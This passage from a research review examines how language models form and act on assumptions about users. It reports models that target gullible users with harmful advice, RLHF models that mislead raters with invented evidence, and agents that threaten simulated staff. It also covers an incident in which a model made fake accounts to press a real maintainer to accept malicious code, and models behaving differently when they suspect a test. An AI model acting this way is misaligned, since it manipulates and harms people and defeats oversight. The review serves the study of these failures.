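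After training, the model encouraged the harmful behavior when it talked to the gullible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.4 among gullible users and lowers it by 0.4 among the others. A model that can't tell them apart loses by encouraging everyone:

0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.4 = −0.384

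A model that can tell gullible users from the others encourages only the gullible ones and gains 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The gain is tiny, but no loss among the other users offsets it, so training still favors targeting the gullible users.

The model also targeted these users when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible, so it may have learned which cues predict a reward without having any notion of gullibility. Its assumed responses were accurate, because these simulated users did reward encouragement. But another copy of Llama played the users, following instructions about how to react. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit differences between users, but not how many real people would reward such advice.

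Because the researchers had planted these differences, they could check whether common tests would detect the result. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Such tests measure average behavior and rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful replies. The targeting became visible when the researchers gave the model two nearly identical conversations with different descriptions of the user. The model's reasoning could have misled anyone who read it, because the reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

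### Learning what convinces raters

Developers more often train chatbots on the judgments of paid raters than on users' thumbs-up clicks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on raters' judgments makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training with a preference model.

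One task was to answer questions about long stories and argue for the answers, and the other was to write computer programs. For the story task, the researchers trained one model with a general preference model and another with a preference model built for that task. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their work more often and accepted more of their mistakes.

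| Task and training | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models appeared to have learned what raters check. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as made-up statistics. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong programs often passed all the tests that raters wrote, typically two or three simple ones per program. The researchers had designed the training reward to imitate this habit by giving credit to any program that passed the two simplest tests, so in the programming task the model exploited a weakness that they had built in.

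Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the model had little chance to succeed honestly on the story task. The code cut off the stories so early that in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models weren't given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The original study's first author replied that human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids.

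When they repeated the training with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they gave the newer model shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounts for most of the improvement. They tested only the general preference model and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

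People did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The critique doesn't change that result, but it does change what we can conclude from it about ordinary training. When a model can't earn rewards by being right, training strongly favors learning what sounds right to people. That incentive may be much weaker when the model has enough information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and they note that training on user feedback has already had this effect in released products.

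### Testing detection methods on planted views

The clearest planted assumption about a user is a fixed gender. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models with a hidden assumption about gender, which researchers later used to test activation oracles. The most reliable way to reveal the assumption was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Methods that read activations also helped, but less. The test was easier than a real search because the auditor model only had to choose between two genders, while someone investigating an ordinary chatbot doesn't know which assumption to look for.

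In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a more open-ended search on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery and deferring to users. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With only ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations worked less well than the best prompting tools.

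Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. When a model had read documents describing its own behavior, the best tool led to a correct guess in more than 80% of investigations. When it had learned from example conversations, the same tool brought only modest gains, which largely disappeared after stronger training not to confess. This suggests that views planted with documents, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, are relatively easy to find. Success also depended on which behavior was hidden. The investigator reliably detected flattery in ordinary conversation, but it identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts, compared with 41 of 64 when it had summaries of longer test conversations.

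Training on documents can also leave traces that make detection too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a single topic. The difference revealed the topic even while the models read the first few words of unrelated web pages. An investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

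A method might therefore detect a planted view about users only because it picks up signs of recent, repetitive training. For this training, Kumar and colleagues gave their main models only documents about AI users. The models trained on text with only 1% such documents would be a fairer test, since they still adopted the view much of the time.

### Whether planted views resemble ordinary ones

Planted beliefs can behave much like beliefs from ordinary training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used synthetic documents to plant 24 false facts in a language model. It tested whether the model used each fact in related tasks, whether it kept the belief when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for things it already knew. Plausible falsehoods often passed these tests. Blatant ones, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, were fragile,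 and probes could tell them apart from genuine knowledge. One model used this false law to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

The claim that most people use AI to exploit others is probably closer to the plausible end, because a model has little firm knowledge that contradicts it. The models' answers to Kumar and colleagues' questions and the results from the truth direction are consistent with this. But the documents presented a single motive as established fact thousands of times, while ordinary text describes a mix of helpful, selfish and dishonest users, so views learned from ordinary text are likely to be weaker and more dependent on context.

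In an exploratory survey, Kumar and colleagues asked five leading models, none given additional training, how common each motive was among AI users. All five gave the largest share to legitimate self-advancement, yet they played the trust game and similar games very differently from one another. Their stated views of users therefore did little to predict how they would treat another player. The planted models, by contrast, differed so much in their stated beliefs that it would have been surprising if their behavior had not differed too.

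Views that a model learns from rewards may differ even more from planted ones, because no document states them. The most direct comparison comes from Wen and colleagues, who used a probe to look for flawed programs from models trained with human feedback. It did little better than guessing, although a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them whenever a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that catch planted deception may fail on deception that arises unintentionally. However, the model with the trigger had learned to write flawed code on purpose, while the other models may have made mistakes without representing them as mistakes, which would have left the probe nothing to find.

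None of these studies trained a model to assume a specific response, such as how much a professor's endorsement raises vaccination bookings. A researcher could do this in two ways. The first is to train a pair of models on reports of vaccination trials, mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary text. In one model's reports, the endorsement would raise bookings from 30% to 45%, and in the other's it would make no difference. The second is to train another pair without such reports, by having each model write letters to simulated patients and rewarding it for each booking. One model's patients would respond at the rates in the first set of reports, and the other's at the rates in the second.

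The researcher would then apply the same forecasts, choices and probes to all four models. A method that recovers the 15-point difference in both pairs is a good candidate for use on ordinary chatbots. If a method works only on the models trained on the reports, it may be detecting the reports' content about patients rather than the models' assumptions about what patients will do.

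## What happens when models act on people

When a model talks to real people in a trial, the transcripts record what it said and the participants' answers record how they reacted. The reactions show whether an approach works, and therefore whether a model that expected it to work was right about people. The model's reason for choosing that approach is harder to establish. It may have expected the approach to work, but it may also have preferred accurate arguments to effective ones, or argued the way people in its training data do.

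### Which arguments change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue, discussed the issue with a model, and rated the statements again. The researchers drew the issues from a list of 707 and told the model which position to argue for. A control group had no such conversation.

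Each model also received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Six prompts each told it to use a particular approach, such as telling stories, showing that other people agree, or presenting a lot of facts and evidence. The eighth described all of these approaches and let the model use any or none of them.

Conversations moved opinions by 8.3 points on average with the basic prompt and by 10.6 points with the prompt to use facts. No other prompt beat the basic one by more than 1.4 points. Deep canvassing (listening to someone at length before arguing) and moral reframing (tying a position to the listener's own values) did worse than the basic prompt, although both work for human campaigners.

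GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it wrote a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Models tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. Across all conversations, another language model with web search rated 81% of their factual claims as accurate, and its scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

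| Change | Extra shift in opinion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts | +2.3 points | −16 points (newer GPT-4o) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Picking replies by their predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |

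False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion better. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident, so the facts themselves may not explain the whole effect.

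### The tactics models choose for themselves

The basic prompt let the models choose their own tactics, and they didn't choose the best ones available. The eighth prompt described using facts alongside the other approaches, but it was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than the prompt that simply told the model to use facts. Models that could choose freely evidently didn't rely on facts enough.

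This could mean that the models underestimate how much facts persuade people. They may instead have limited their factual claims because making more would have meant making more false ones, or they may have imitated how persuasive people usually sound without estimating the effect on the listener. They might also have treated the conversation as a test that wouldn't affect anyone's opinion.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask each model beforehand how many points it expects each approach to move people. A model that expects stories to work best is wrong about people, while one that correctly ranks facts first but still tells stories has some other reason for choosing them. The transcripts could also show whether a model changes its approach after a listener objects, which it would have no reason to do if it were indifferent to the reaction. Researchers could also tell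 some models that the listener is a real voter and others that the listener is simulated, to test whether this changes how they persuade. None of these tests would show when a model tries to persuade someone without being told to, because every model in these trials was instructed to persuade.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, so the predictions of people's reactions were at least partly right. The gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate successful conversations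 had no significant effect on persuasion.

### Tailoring arguments to one person

Information about the participant made little difference in these trials. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also facts such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) suggests, but doesn't establish, a larger role for personalization. Participants held short live debates with another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents when it had personal information about the participant. Without that information, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). However, two effects of nearly the same size can differ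 in statistical significance. Testing whether personalization helps requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information.

Since then, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has reported that AI is more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. Moore and colleagues point out that such success doesn't require a detailed model of each listener, and the larger trials are consistent with this. But those trials don't show whether the models misjudged individuals or whether people respond too similarly for tailoring messages to help.

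### What flattery does to people

Models also influence users by affirming what they have done. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the top comment had found the poster at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The models had to answer with only a verdict, so a gentle tone can't explain the result. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, though, since one top comment is an imperfect standard.

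The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after the affirming AI than after the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

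| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the AI again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI 6% to 9% more. One possible reason they were less willing to make amends is that the affirming AI mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often.

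Neither experiment included a neutral AI or a group that got no advice. The differences between groups therefore combine the effect of affirmation with the effect of criticism, and the critical version in the second experiment was unusually harsh. Both experiments measured intentions, which tend to change more than behavior does. "Dependence" in the title refers to what people said about future use, and nobody tracked whether they used the AI again.

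### Whether people want validation

These ratings confirm that people reward validation, but only modestly. In the second experiment, the affirming AI scored 0.46 points higher, an increase of about 9%, so the AI that treated people's own conduct as unjustified must still have averaged roughly 5 out of 7. A model that expects users to react badly to criticism is overestimating how much they mind it. But even a small advantage can matter when a system is trained on ratings.

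The ratings are weaker evidence that people want validation for its own sake, because participants described the affirming AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Someone who wanted an honest verdict and believed they had received one would also be pleased to learn that they were right. The chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment were unlabeled, so participants there may also have mistaken affirmation for an objective verdict. A better test would tell people that one AI sides with nearly everyone and then let them choose which AI to ask.

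It is also not certain that validation is against people's interests. In the imagined disputes, other people had judged the person to be at fault, so being less willing to apologize is probably a bad outcome. But in the second experiment, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Following up with both sides of each conflict some weeks later would show whether validation left people worse off. The evidence so far suggests that a model's assumptions about what people will rate highly can be correct even when its advice harms them.

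The researchers told the AI which side to take in these experiments, so the results don't explain why ordinary models flatter people. A model may flatter because it predicts that the user will approve, imitates supportive conversations between friends, treats a forum post as fiction, or applies lax standards however the user reacts. To test the first explanation, researchers could give the model a record showing that the user consistently rates frank answers higher. The model should then become more critical if it flatters because it predicts approval, but there is no particular reason to expect this if it imitates supportive friends or applies lax standards. To test whether it treats the post as fiction, researchers could tell it that the conflict is real and that the user will act on the answer.

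### Threats in a simulated office

A threat is a cruder way to influence someone. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed AI agents in simulated companies. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes this work as testing whether the agents could decide to threaten or harm company representatives. In some cases, a model predicted in its written reasoning that the person would give in, and then made the threat.

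That prediction is an assumed response stated in words, but the person was fictional, so there is no human reaction to compare it with. Researchers couldn't ethically threaten real employees to see how they react, and asking people how they would respond is a poor substitute, as Hofling and colleagues' study of nurses showed.

The model may also have made the threat for reasons other than the prediction it wrote, since models' reasoning often omits what influenced them. Many stories have a scene in which an AI threatens someone who stands in its way, and a model continuing such a story will naturally write a character who expects the threat to work. Or the model may have recognized the scenario as a test and concluded that nobody could get hurt. A model indifferent to the person's reaction might make the threat whether or not it expected the person to yield.

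### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network that AISI had built. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

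In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving the change. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), a mistake in the instructions had made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules, and the model told the maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the code (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*), and AISI found no resulting harm.

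The model may have used several accounts because it expected apparent support from other people to sway the maintainer, but it need not have thought this was likely. If the permitted routes had failed and sending a few extra messages took almost no effort, even a 1% chance of success would have made the tactic worth trying. The refusal doesn't show whether the expectation was accurate, because one maintainer can refuse even if half of all maintainers would have given in.

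### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation with a simulated internet, so that no real person was involved. An agent working on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary just before the model submitted the code, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

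When questioned separately after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

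The attacks did not become rarer as the model's answers changed, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. The model may still have revived that belief once it returned to the task. It also gave poor reasons for the belief. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although people who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that the model's drive to complete the task shaped its conclusion. If so, the plan to attack partly produced the belief that the maintainer was simulated.

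Alternatively, the model may have recognized the replay as a simulation. The researchers examined this in a larger test with eight models and 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, more than any other model, but stated in fewer than 10% that its tools' results were fabricated. It also described the internet services as real more often than as simulated. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of samples but stated in 89% that the results were fabricated, so its conduct is much harder to interpret.

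Newer Claude models did far better in this test. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of samples and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also wrote that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. Their restraint may therefore depend partly on what they expect of the evaluators who will read the transcript.

### Telling the explanations apart

Indifference here could mean not caring whether the maintainer gets hurt, or not considering how the maintainer will react. The replays mainly concern harm. When Mythos 5 gave up on an attack, it mainly cited practical barriers in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. A model can give little weight to harm and still estimate carefully whether someone will give in.

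The replay edits changed the evidence that the maintainer was real, but they didn't systematically vary how the maintainer was likely to react. Further replays could vary each feature separately, in simulations that can't reach anyone outside. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the fake accounts, and the same comparisons would work for the threats in the simulated office.

| Explanation | Record that would support it |
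|---|---|
| The model expects the person to yield | It drops the tactic when notes say that this person ignores pressure, and uses it more when notes say that pressure has worked before |
| The model imitates stories | It applies pressure when the scene resembles a familiar plot, but much less in a dull scene with the same aims and the same chance of success |
| The model believes the scene is unreal | It stops once it accepts, while working on the task, that the person is real |
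| The model is indifferent to the person's reaction | It acts the same way whatever the notes say about the person, and doesn't adjust after a refusal |

Several of these explanations may be true at once, so the researchers should test the changes in combination as well as one at a time. In a separate conversation, where the model has no task to complete, they should also ask it how likely this maintainer is to approve the change with the extra accounts and without them. If the two forecasts are equal but the model creates the accounts anyway, its forecasts are a poor guide to its behavior. If the accounts raise the forecast, and the model stops creating them when it reads in the notes that they won't help, it was probably expecting the maintainer to give in.
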